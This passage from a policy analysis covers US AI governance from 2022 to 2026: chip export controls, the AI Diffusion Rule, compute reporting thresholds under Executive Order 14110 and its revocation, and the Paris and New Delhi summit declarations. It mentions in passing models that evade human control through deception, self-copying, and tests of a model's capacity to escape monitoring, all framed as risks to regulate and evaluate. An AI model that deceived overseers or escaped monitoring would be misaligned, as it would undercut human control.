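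BIS added 140 names to the Entity List in the same package. It set special restrictions on foreign-made goods for 16 listed organisations, nine of them new. It also wrote new foreign direct product rules for equipment, since a Chinese factory that cannot buy an American machine may find a similar one elsewhere. Alston & Bird (2024) also note a control on software keys, the codes that unlock a program or keep it running, so a factory that already had the software could have trouble renewing its access.

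BIS told commenters in 2023 that its controls aimed at "key gateway items" that Chinese companies needed but China did not make. Each control therefore becomes less effective as China learns to make the item it covers.

### January 2025: the whole world in three groups

A week before Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, under which advanced AI chips needed a licence to go anywhere in the world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) again cited Chinese companies that had used foreign subsidiaries to buy chips. The rule divided the world into three groups:

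- **Close partners.** Companies from 18 places, including Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, could generally buy without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain conditions.
- **China and other countries under US arms embargoes, plus Macau.** The existing presumption of denial stayed in place.
- **Everyone else.** These countries, which included India, Israel and Poland, could buy limited quantities.

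According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), each country in the last group could import chips with a combined TPP of 790 million from 2025 to 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. BIS would normally approve licences up to the cap and refuse them beyond it, but it could double the cap for a government that gave security assurances. Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer each year, or about 1,700 H100s, needed no licence.

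BIS said the caps would let these countries develop any model short of the frontier. But a cluster of 50,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations, the scale of a frontier training run in early 2025, in about two months. This assumes each chip runs at 40% of its top speed on 16-bit numbers, which is about 990 trillion operations a second. However, no country was likely to put its whole allowance into one cluster, and BIS expected leading developers to build far larger clusters by the end of the decade.

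Trusted data-centre operators could get a general authorisation to build abroad without counting each shipment against a country's cap. An operator from the United States or a close partner could put no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the United States and its close partners, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. American operators also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. The rule therefore directly restricted where American cloud companies could build, but it did not cap their total capacity. A company could expand abroad by building more in the United States.

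The rule also covered the trained parameters of the most powerful closed models. BIS abandoned it in May 2025, the month most of its requirements were due to apply.

### What the controls cost American and allied companies

In 2022 BIS expected the new rule to bring in 1,700 more licence applications a year, 1,600 of them for chips and related items. It acknowledged that the rule might disrupt supply chains but gave no estimate of lost sales.

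American companies also estimated how much the controls would reduce their sales. In October 2022 the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials cut its sales forecast for the quarter by about $400 million, and its competitor Lam Research expected to lose $2 billion to $2.5 billion in sales in 2023. Nvidia said in late 2023 that China and the other affected countries had accounted for 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue. By the following quarter, China's share had fallen to a mid-single-digit percentage.

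These figures overstate the damage to the companies as a whole. Nvidia's total revenue kept rising because customers elsewhere wanted more chips than it could supply. Chinese factories also bought large numbers of older machines that the rules still allowed, and ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, made almost half of its system sales to China in early 2024.

The longer-term losses are harder to estimate. Companies warned BIS that sales to China helped pay for American research, and that foreign customers would replace American products with others, including Chinese ones. Some also expected exporters to stop legal sales for fear of misreading the complicated rules. BIS conceded that the controls might give Chinese suppliers an opening, but said such concerns "cannot deter" it from protecting national security.

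Under Biden, industry pressure affected the exceptions to the rules and their wording, but it did not stop BIS from tightening the main controls. In 2022 BIS let companies keep using Chinese plants for six months to assemble and test chips for customers outside China. It also promised case-by-case review for factories in China owned by companies from the US or allied countries, which helped the South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix. In 2023 it replaced vague wording about which products the rules covered with a specific list, as exporters had asked.

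### Military denial, a lead, or time for safety

BIS gave a military reason for every round of controls. It said the first was meant to stop China from buying or making "certain high-end chips used in military applications", as quoted in Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022). The rule itself mentions nuclear weapons design, hypersonic missiles and electronic warfare, along with surveillance that violates human rights. Evidence for the concern dated back to 2015, when BIS put China's National University of Defense Technology on the Entity List for using American processors in two supercomputers that officials believed were supporting work on nuclear weapons.

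The controls apply to every buyer in China, so sales to a shopping app need a licence just as sales to a weapons laboratory do. BIS says that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between civilian and military industry, makes the two hard to separate. One commenter objected that Chinese military systems mostly run on older, Chinese-made chips. BIS accepted that this might be true of some weapons but said that the most advanced ones needed better chips.

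In January 2025 BIS added that "even small quantities" of advanced chips could help the Chinese military. If so, a control with a purely military aim has to block nearly every shipment, because a few smuggled ones might be enough for a weapons laboratory. A control that lets some chips through can still hold back companies that need tens of thousands of them to train frontier models. The repeated attention to training capability therefore suggests a broader aim than keeping chips from the military.

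Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had described such an aim three weeks before the first rule. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said the United States used to try to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" of its competitors, but that for foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, "we must maintain as large of ..." He also said the sanctions on Russia had shown that export controls could "impose costs on adversaries" as well as prevent particular sales.

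Sullivan was speaking about a few technologies, and BIS denied imposing the controls as "protective trade measures". The 2022 rule was not meant to restrict older types of chip, as a general attempt to hold back China's economy presumably would have. But in 2023 BIS called the controls consistent with the policy Sullivan had described, and the AI Diffusion Rule treats American leadership in AI as a national security interest in its own right. On this evidence, officials wanted a lead in advanced computing largely, though not only, for military reasons.

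There is much less evidence that the aim was to gain time for safety. Sullivan did not mention this aim in his speech, and BIS did not give it as a reason in 2022 or 2023. In January 2025, however, BIS said the benefits of slowing the spread of the most advanced systems included a better understanding of each generation of models and "the development of safety mitigations" before those systems reached the rest of the world.

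That is a real safety argument, but it concerns access abroad. The chip rules did not require American developers to slow down or to spend any of the time gained on safety research. Any evidence that the Biden administration wanted the lead for that purpose would have to come from its domestic policy, where the main binding measure was a reporting requirement.

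## The rule that developers report large training runs, and its revocation

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required American AI developers to tell the government about their largest training runs. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months later.

Within four months of the revocation, the Trump administration also dropped an export rule that used the same threshold. This makes the revocation harder to interpret, although it looks like good evidence for the prediction that a leading state refuses even limits that burden it little.

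### What developers had to report

The official text, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to do so. The reports had to cover:

- **Training.** What the company was doing or planning, and how it protected the process against sophisticated attackers.
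- **Weights.** Who owned and held the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and how the company guarded them. Anyone who steals the weights has the model.
- **Safety tests.** The results of red-teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model, and what the company had done to make the model safer.

Anyone who acquired, built or owned a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. This duty could apply to a cloud company that trained no models of its own.

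The order defined a dual-use foundation model as a general-purpose model that had at least tens of billions of parameters and could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were models that help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, that find and exploit software flaws, or that evade human control through deception. A model counted even if the developer had added safeguards against these uses.

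The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards agency, was to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, the testing requirement only required companies to hand over the results of any tests they had run on certain dangers, such as biological weapons and a model's ability to copy itself. It did not require them to run such tests, so a company that had run none would have had little to report.

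The order drew its legal authority from the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence and demand information from companies. In January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department had begun using the Act to require reports from developers.

### How much computing 10^26 operations is

The order used computing as a stand-in for danger because a developer knows roughly how much computing a training run will take, whereas nobody can test a model before it exists. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the reporting duty applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. It also applied to computing clusters that stood in one data centre, had fast enough links between their machines and could in theory perform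 10^20 operations a second.

Take a developer with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose again that they work at 40% of their top speed. Each then does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second:

- 20,000 × 4 × 10^14 = 8 × 10^18 operations a second for the whole cluster
- 10^26 ÷ (8 × 10^18) = 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days

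The same cluster would pass the biological threshold in three and a half hours. A hundred H100s would pass it in 29 days, so that threshold could apply to a small company or a well-equipped university laboratory.

The cluster itself would not have to be reported, because its theoretical maximum at 16 bits is about 2 × 10^19 operations a second, a fifth of the 10^20 threshold. Reaching the threshold would take about 100,000 H100s at 16 bits, or about 50,000 at 8 bits, where the chip is twice as fast. The order did not specify which precision to use. A cluster rated at exactly 10^20 and working at 40% of its top speed could finish a run of 10^26 operations in 29 days.

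These thresholds were aimed at the next generation of models. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model when Biden signed the order, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, a fifth of the reporting threshold.

### The proposal for quarterly reports

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to make the reporting duty permanent. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) proposed adding it to existing regulations on surveys of defence-related industries. Developers and cluster owners would report every quarter and include their plans for the following six months, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*. BIS would then send them further questions. The proposal kept the thresholds of 10^26 operations for models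 and 10^20 operations a second for clusters, but raised the minimum link speed for a covered cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits a second.

If this rule had been in force and a developer had planned to start its 145-day run on 1 September 2025, the developer would have had to include the plan in its April report. The government would have known about the model about five months before training began and nine months before it finished. It would have had time to ask how the company would protect the weights, or to prepare tests of the finished model. The rule would not have given BIS power to delay the run.

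Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* notes that the duty would have fallen on "covered U.S. persons". BIS expected that to mean only a few "well-resourced technology companies", according to Hinckley Allen's *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*, which also warned of civil and criminal penalties. The maximum criminal penalty for wilfully refusing to supply information under the Defense Production Act is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, far below the $1 million and 20 years for a wilful breach of export controls.

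BIS justified the proposal mainly on national defence grounds. Paul, Weiss' *Commerce Proposes Rule to Collect Frontier AI and Computing Cluster Data* describes the proposal's aims as national security and a competitive defence industry, and quotes the Commerce Department's hope that reports would help it "keep pace with new developments in AI technology". The choice of statute encouraged this emphasis, because an agency that collects information under a defence production law has to explain how the information serves defence, even if it also wants to know whether a model is safe.

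Hinckley Allen expected a final rule within months, but BIS had not issued one when Biden left office, and it never did.

### The revocation and the reasons for it

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 in Executive Order 14148, as part of a long list of revocations. It was the 59th item, section 2(ggg), according to a note to the US Code on CustomsMobile, a trade-law website. In the introduction to the list, Trump complained about diversity programmes, border policy and climate regulation under Biden, but gave no specific reason for revoking the AI order.

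The administration gave its reasons three days later in Executive Order 14179, which described the policies it was replacing as barriers to innovation. The order made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and called for AI systems free of "ideological bias". It also directed officials to draw up an action plan and review everything agencies had done under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025). A White House fact sheet added that Biden's order had imposed "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on companies. Neither document estimated the cost of the reports.

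The reporting duty took up about one of the order's 36 pages in the Federal Register. Much of the rest dealt with matters such as discrimination, workers' rights and the government's own use of AI. The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal the order on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. Revoking the whole order kept that promise, so the revocation alone is weak evidence of what Trump's officials thought of reports on training runs.

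The Trump administration could have kept the reports and dropped the rest of Biden's order. The revocation did not affect the Defense Production Act, so BIS could have finished its rule under that statute, or Trump could have issued a short order requiring them. The administration did neither, which suggests at least that it saw little value in the reports.

### The same threshold in an export rule

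The Biden administration used the 10^26 figure again in its last days. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, best known for sorting countries into three groups for chip sales, also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights private.

Under the Biden administration's 2023 order, an American company that trained a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations had to report the run, but it could then release the model at home without anyone's approval. The administration's Diffusion Rule also allowed the company to serve foreign users over the internet, because the weights would stay on its own computers. But the company needed a licence before it could give the weights to, for example, an Indian company to run on Indian servers.

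The export rule left one large gap by exempting models whose weights the developer had published. The same company could have posted its weights online, without a licence, for anyone in China or elsewhere to download. BIS argued that open models were less capable than the best closed ones and brought economic benefits. The exemption still left American developers free to make a decision with far greater consequences than a single sale to India.

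The 2023 order was partly aimed at foreigners. Section 4.2(c) directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who used their computers to train a large model that could be used for cyberattacks. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to pass on the same information and verify their customers' identities. The department proposed such rules in January 2024 but had not finalized them a year later.

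| | Reports on American developers | Reports on foreign cloud customers | Licences for model weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source | Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 |
| Threshold | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological models | 10^26 operations on a cluster of at least 10^20 a second | 10^26 operations, closed models only |
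| Who had to act | American developers | American cloud companies and their foreign resellers | Exporters of the weights |
| What they had to do | Report plans, security and test results | Report the customer and the training run | Get a licence, unless an exception applied |
| Type of restraint | Self | Rivals | Rivals |
| Legal power | Defense Production Act | Emergency powers over foreign transactions | Export control law |
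| How it ended | Trump revoked the order in January 2025 | Trump revoked the order in January 2025 | BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule |

The interim threshold was oddly lenient for foreign customers. It covered only runs of more than 10^26 operations on clusters that could perform 10^20 operations a second. A foreign company that rented 20,000 H100s for longer than 145 days would meet the first condition but not the second, so its cloud provider would not have had to report the run, although an American developer would have had to report the same one.

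Biden's use of 10^26 fits the idea that a leading state restrains rivals more than itself. Trump's decisions about it fit less well. He ended the self-restraint at once and the weights licence four months later, before companies had to comply with it. By revoking the whole 2023 order he also threw out the reports on foreign training runs, which a president who simply preferred to restrain rivals would have had reason to keep. (The identity checks on cloud customers had a separate basis in an order that Trump himself had signed in January 2021, and that one survived.)

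The government also gave similar reasons for ending the two policies. BIS said in May 2025 that the Diffusion Rule would have "stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with new requirements, much as the White House had said of the reporting duty. But BIS also complained that the Diffusion Rule offended friendly countries. A dislike of burdens on American companies explains both decisions better than a preference for restraining rivals does. It doesn't explain why the main controls on chip sales to China stayed in place that spring, since they burdened American companies too.

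### How much restraint the revocation removed

The revocation changed almost nothing about what companies were free to do. The order had not limited the size of training runs or required models to meet a safety standard. A developer could have reported that its model gave novices real help with biological weapons and released the model the next day. The government would have needed some other legal power to stop the release.

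The revocation ended the government's right to information about large training runs. Developers still provided some information voluntarily. Leading developers had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would test their models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in 2024 to let a federal institute examine theirs. But companies can withdraw from these arrangements, and those with the most worrying results have the most reason to. When the government returned to reviewing models before release in 2026, it again relied on developers' consent.

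Critics had already attacked the legal basis. House Republicans held a hearing in March 2024 titled "White House Overreach on AI", and opponents argued that a law for military supply was never meant to supervise commercial software in peacetime. Defenders could reply that BIS had long used the same statute to survey industries that matter to defence, and that the order required only information. But the critics have a point about where this might lead. If a president can declare a commercial technology relevant to defence and then collect its developers' safety tests indefinitely, Congress has little say in how the government oversees that technology.

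NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, argued that the order's wide-ranging rules would keep new companies out of the market. The reporting duty seems unlikely to do that for the largest runs. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour for each chip, the 145-day run on 20,000 H100s costs about $140 million. Paying ten people $300,000 each to write reports full-time would add about 2%. At the biological threshold of 10^23 operations, however, a run costs only about $140,000 at the same price, so even one extra employee would add substantially to the cost.

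The critics' better argument was that reporting would be a first step towards licensing. Once officials have a list of every large training run, they can much more easily require a licence for each one, and BIS, the agency that would have kept the list, already issues licences. Defenders of the rule might well accept this prediction and see it as a reason to support the rule. If AI does become dangerous, a government that already knows who is training what can act within weeks instead of first having to find out. The two sides disagree more about whether the government should ever be able to stop a training run than about the cost of reports.

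This fits one explanation the race models allow for a leader refusing a limit that would barely burden it, which is that the leader expects something more burdensome to follow. It also fits a change of party, given the promise in the platform. Lobbying explains less, because although trade associations and some investors opposed the order, the leading developers had already promised to do much of what it required.

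The order is some evidence of what Biden wanted the American lead for, but not much. It said that the pace of AI "compels the United States to lead", and that leadership also meant pioneering safeguards and promoting them abroad, including among competitors. This comes closer than anything in the chip rules to a plan to use the lead for safety. But the order let each developer decide how much of its time to spend on safety. A government that meant to give up some of its lead to be more cautious would at some point have had to ask companies to wait, and the order created no way to do that.

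### What the threshold would catch in 2026

If the rule had survived unchanged, it would not have covered some of the most capable models of 2026. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Many took considerably less. According to a post on the forum LessWrong (backslashN 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*), the company later clarified that the figure covers all of training, including reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results.

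Vladimir Nesov, a commenter who replied to backslashN, thinks that Anthropic's largest models, Fable and Mythos, probably did exceed 10^26 operations. He guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26, and that methods developed since then can achieve the same result with a third of the computing. If he is right, a developer could now match Fable 5 with a run of about 10^26 operations, and any further gain in efficiency would put such a model below the rule's threshold.

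Better methods weaken any fixed threshold in this way. A week after the revocation, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) pointed to another weakness. Governments had assumed that developers would keep improving models by scaling up pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Companies were turning instead to methods such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. The computing that a finished model uses to reason doesn't count towards a training threshold.

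Kaplan's figures show that models with similar pretraining results can differ in ability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet performed almost identically after pretraining but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better in pretraining than the company's reasoning model o3, yet scored 137 to o3's 149. This evidence is a stronger argument against thresholds based on pretraining alone than against the order's 10^26 threshold, because the order's wording covered all the computing used to train a model.

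The reporting duty could still have worked. The order required the Commerce Department to update the thresholds regularly, and the department could have lowered the model threshold to 10^25 operations. The cluster of 20,000 H100s would reach that in about two weeks, so the rule would have covered many more developers, including some whose models were well behind the frontier. The separate duty to report clusters would also have remained more effective, because a company that trains several models below the model threshold and serves them to millions of users still needs very large data centres.

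The weights licence would have become outdated in the same way. Its 10^26 threshold would have left most of the year's Claude models free for export unless BIS lowered it, and laws in California and New York that borrowed the figure face a similar problem. backslashN worries that international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters will also be harder to enforce if a dangerous model needs less computing than the agreements' designers assumed, because a secret project could use a smaller, less conspicuous cluster.

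Kaplan would rather judge models by what they can do. He proposes testing a finished model's abilities, its capacity to escape monitoring, and how much AI contributes to building the next system, with outside evaluators given access inside the companies. The 2023 order also defined dual-use models by their dangerous abilities, and used the computing threshold as a provisional way to find them. But developers can test a model's abilities only once it exists, so a rule that relied on these tests alone would give up the months of warning that a report on planned training could provide.

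## The refusal to sign the Paris summit declaration

On 11 February 2025, three weeks after Trump revoked the reporting rule, the United States declined to sign a declaration on AI at a summit in Paris. Britain also declined, but about 60 governments signed, including China's. The declaration was not binding and set no limits, so the United States was not rejecting a limit on itself by refusing to sign. A year later, the same administration endorsed a similar declaration in New Delhi.

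### What the signatories agreed to

The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) has six numbered paragraphs, and a note at the top limits it to civil uses of AI. A week before the summit, EU officials were treating it as a non-binding instrument ("NBI"), according to the Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025).

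Paragraph 3 lists six priorities. One is to make AI "sustainable for people and the planet", and another is to help innovation thrive while "avoiding market concentration". American companies dominate the markets for AI models and chips, so they would have the most to lose if governments acted on that phrase. The last priority is more cooperation on "international governance". The paragraph also announces some projects, including a public-interest AI platform founded by nine countries and an observatory of AI's energy use. Signing did not oblige a government to join or pay for any of them.

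The declaration comes closest to a promise in paragraph 4, where participants "reaffirmed their commitment to initiate" two United Nations bodies, a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN General Assembly had already backed both in September 2024, when Biden was president. The signatories also wanted a "global reflection" on AI governance, covering safety, human rights, gender equality, linguistic diversity and intellectual property.

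Paragraph 5, on safety, is three sentences long. The signatories commended the earlier AI summits at Bletchley Park and Seoul, noted the voluntary commitments launched there, and said they would keep working on transparency and on AI's risks to "information integrity". They did not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control over AI. They promised no tests of models and set no level of danger at which a developer should stop.

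The first list of signatories includes 57 countries, counting Estonia once although it appears twice. The Law Gazette later put the number at 60 national governments, plus the EU and the African Union. Some American organisations signed even though the US government refused. The first list includes the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group in Washington, and Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models.

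### Vance's speech

The United States declined to give its reasons for not signing, according to the Law Gazette. The best substitute is Vice President J. D. Vance's speech at the summit that day, although he did not mention the declaration. In the transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he begins by saying he has come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety.

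Vance argued against "excessive regulation" partly on grounds of growth. He said AI could bring an industrial revolution on the scale of the steam engine, but only if rules did not deter innovators from taking risks. He attributed the American lead to an "open regulatory environment".

He also argued that regulation protects large companies from small ones. He said that small firms face endless costs to comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and that some block European users to avoid it. He urged governments to ask who would benefit when a "massive incumbent" requests safety rules. This argument is stronger against the GDPR, which applies to small companies, than against Biden's reporting requirement, which fell mainly on large ones.

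In his speech, Vance did not reject all rules. He wanted international regimes that foster AI instead of strangling it, and he added near the end that safety concerns do not all "go out the window". The fault he promised to correct in American AI was ideological bias, and a promise to "ensure" that American systems are free of it is itself a demand on American developers.

To "safeguard America's advantage", Vance pledged that the most powerful AI systems would be built in the United States "with American designed and manufactured chips". The manufacturing part was an ambition, because Nvidia still relied on factories in Taiwan. The rest resembled the requirement in Biden's AI Diffusion Rule that American cloud companies keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

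In February 2026, however, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, told an audience in New Delhi that Trump had repealed that rule, which had put countries like India in a "supposed second tier" (Kratsios 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). Officials still wanted the US to lead the world in AI, but they now put more weight on selling American AI abroad.

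Vance also warned about authoritarian governments. He promised to protect American AI and chips from theft, to work with allies to extend these protections, and to "close pathways to adversaries attaining AI capabilities that threaten all of our people". His examples of cheap, subsidised technology, CCTV and 5G equipment, left little doubt that he meant China, though he did not name it. He said that partnering with such regimes meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master".

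Vance was therefore openly asking other governments to regulate American companies less and to help restrict America's adversaries more, a policy of restraint on rivals without self-restraint. He ended by recalling that he had held a sword that once belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette. He said such weapons are dangerous "in the wrong hands" but tools for liberty in the right ones, and that it would be a mistake to "hold ourselves back" on AI.

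Vance's comparison of AI to a sword accepts that AI could be dangerous, but treats the danger as depending on who holds it. A sword carries no risk of a disaster that hurts both sides, and in most of the race models that risk is the leader's reason for caution. If Vance meant the comparison seriously, his view is close to the security formula in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, which also leaves out disaster.

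### Britain's reasons, and the complaint that the text was too weak

The British minister Baroness Twycross (2025) explained her government's refusal in a letter to another member of the House of Lords. She wrote that the government had agreed with much of the declaration, but that the text did not offer "enough practical clarity on global governance" or deal sufficiently with "harder questions around national security". Britain did sign separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit. A Downing Street spokesman denied that Britain was following Washington, saying "This isn't about the US", according to The Independent's *AI communique did not reflect UK’s stance on ‘opportunity and security’* (2025).

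The British complaint fits the text. A declaration restricted to civil uses leaves out much of national security, and a "global reflection" is not a concrete plan. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, still found it "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with, in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The two views are compatible, because the government was objecting to what the declaration left out. But Britain later endorsed the New Delhi text, which is no stronger on national security, so stronger language on that subject can't have been a firm condition for signing.

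Some advocates of AI safety also thought the Paris text too weak to sign. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a missed opportunity, and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *India, China, over 50 other countries sign declaration*, reported that the summit had sidelined discussion of AI's risks. Three Oxford scholars, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, agreed that the declaration had moved away from the "AI safety" focus of earlier summits, but welcomed the change. The fact-checking charity Full Fact thought Britain should have signed anyway, and argued in *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025) that the refusal damaged the country's standing.

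A government could therefore have signed or refused regardless of how worried it was about catastrophic risks. The American refusal and China's signature are equally poor evidence about the two governments' attitudes to safety. Vance's speech is much better evidence about Washington's, because in it he gave safety a low priority in his own words.

### The US record at other summits and at the United Nations

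| Date | Text or decision | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nov. 2023 | Bletchley Declaration on AI safety | Signed | Signed |
| Feb. 2025 | Paris declaration | Declined | Signed |
| Aug. 2025 | UN resolution creating the scientific panel and the dialogue | Let it pass by consensus | Joined the consensus |
| Feb. 2026 | Appointment of the UN panel's members | Voted against | Voted in favour |
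| Feb. 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | Endorsed | Endorsed |

In 2023, the Biden administration signed the Bletchley Declaration along with 27 other countries, including China, and the EU. The signatories warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and said that the developers of these models had a particularly strong responsibility for safety. Like the Paris declaration, the Bletchley text was not binding, but its language was much more alarming. The difference between 2023 and early 2025 fits the change of party in the White House well, but the Trump administration's later record is less consistent.

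In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue that the Paris signatories had supported. No country, including the United States, asked for a vote. At the same meeting, however, the United States forced a vote on a routine resolution about cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics and was the only country to vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

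A month later the American position sounded absolute. Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States "totally reject[s] all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI, a position close in spirit to the administration's AI Action Plan of July. The United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General* also quotes his attack on "ideological fixations" with social equity, "climate catastrophism" and "so-called 'existential risks'". China, by contrast, supported a central role for the UN.

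Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, replied that it was a "misrepresentation" to describe the UN as regulating AI, and that regulation would stay with national governments, according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. His description fits the panel, whose 40 experts are to write an annual report that brings together existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. They have no power over any company or government, although a report could give governments reasons to regulate.

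When the General Assembly appointed those experts in February 2026, the United States did demand a vote and lost by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. Newsday reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia and China. The American representative objected "with sovereignty in mind" and called the two bodies a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. She also said the UN should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would "determine economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

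That vote is better evidence than the Paris refusal for the idea that a leading state rejects even minor limits. The United States actively opposed a body that could only publish reports, and its representative gave competition as a reason. Still, a research panel is very different from a limit on AI development.

At the New Delhi summit later that month, Kratsios again rejected "global governance of AI" and advised other countries against joining "purely symbolic" international efforts. The United States then endorsed the summit's non-binding declaration, which was published on Saturday, a day late (Fortune, 2026). The text lists 87 countries as endorsers, including the United States, Britain and China, along with the EU and a UN agricultural fund (AI Impact Summit, 2026).

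### Why Washington signed one text and not the other

The two declarations are useful to compare because the same administration considered both and neither was binding. Both also address poorer countries' access to AI and AI's energy use.

The New Delhi declaration is worded very differently from the Paris one. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times, compared with once in the Paris text. Its signatories promised to respect "national sovereignty", and it does not mention the UN panel or the dialogue. It also does not use the words "inclusive", "sustainable", "governance", "safety" or "human rights", all of which appear in the Paris declaration.

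This contrast may exist because American officials were willing to sign a non-binding text only if nobody could later use it as the basis for a binding rule. Repeating "voluntary" ten times makes such use harder. Critics of Biden's reporting duty similarly feared that reports would lead to licences. A dislike of all limits is a less plausible explanation, because it would have led the administration to refuse both texts or, since neither contained a limit, to sign both.

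The administration may have objected to the language. At the time, The Independent mentioned reports that American officials had questioned the phrase "sustainable and inclusive". In New Delhi, Kratsios called climate and equity, roughly the two ideas in the Paris declaration's title, "ideological, risk-focused obsessions". But a year after Paris, the administration accepted sections on "Access for Social Empowerment" and energy efficiency, which suggests that it objected to the vocabulary and its political associations more than to the subjects.

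An objection to global institutions also fits the contrast, and the vote on the UN panel shows that the objection was real by 2026. If the panel was the reason for refusing to sign in Paris, the obvious time to oppose it was August 2025, when the General Assembly created it, but the United States let the resolution pass. Perhaps the administration's view hardened that autumn.

The refusal could also have been a signal to Europe about its rules. In Paris, Vance complained about the GDPR and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online content. He said America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. Trump and Vance had already accused the EU of targeting firms such as Apple, Meta and Google, according to Bloomberg Government's *Vance Warns Europe Against Over-Regulation of Emerging AI*. The R Street Institute, a free-market think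 tank in Washington, praised the speech in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* and described it as a rejection of "European-style" regulation.

This explanation fits the speech better than the refusal. The declaration did not call for anyone to adopt European law, and India had co-hosted the summit with France. DW reported that President Emmanuel Macron also told the summit he favoured cutting red tape, although he thought people would not trust AI without some regulation. But the comparison with New Delhi can't rule the explanation out, because the main host changed from France to India when the wording changed.

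The declaration's language and institutions together seem the most likely reasons for the refusal. Because the declaration contained both, the evidence doesn't show how much each mattered. Timing may also have mattered. In February 2025 the administration was three weeks old and had only just ordered its officials to write an AI action plan. By February 2026 it had a programme for exporting American AI, and Kratsios was in New Delhi offering loans, technical volunteers and partnerships to the countries he hoped would buy it.

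## The 2025 AI Action Plan and the campaign against state AI laws

On 23 July 2025 the Trump White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the strategy that the president had ordered in January. The plan treats AI as a contest for global dominance. It calls for tighter controls on adversaries and fewer rules at home, much as one would expect of a leading state that prefers to restrain others. But it also calls for the government to test American models for dangers, and its position on state AI laws was milder than the one Trump soon took. By December he had ordered federal lawyers to challenge those laws in court.

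### Three pillars and a race

Kratsios signed the introduction with David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, and Marco Rubio, who signed as national security adviser. They wrote that America must win the AI race "just like we won the space race". In a statement at the front, Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

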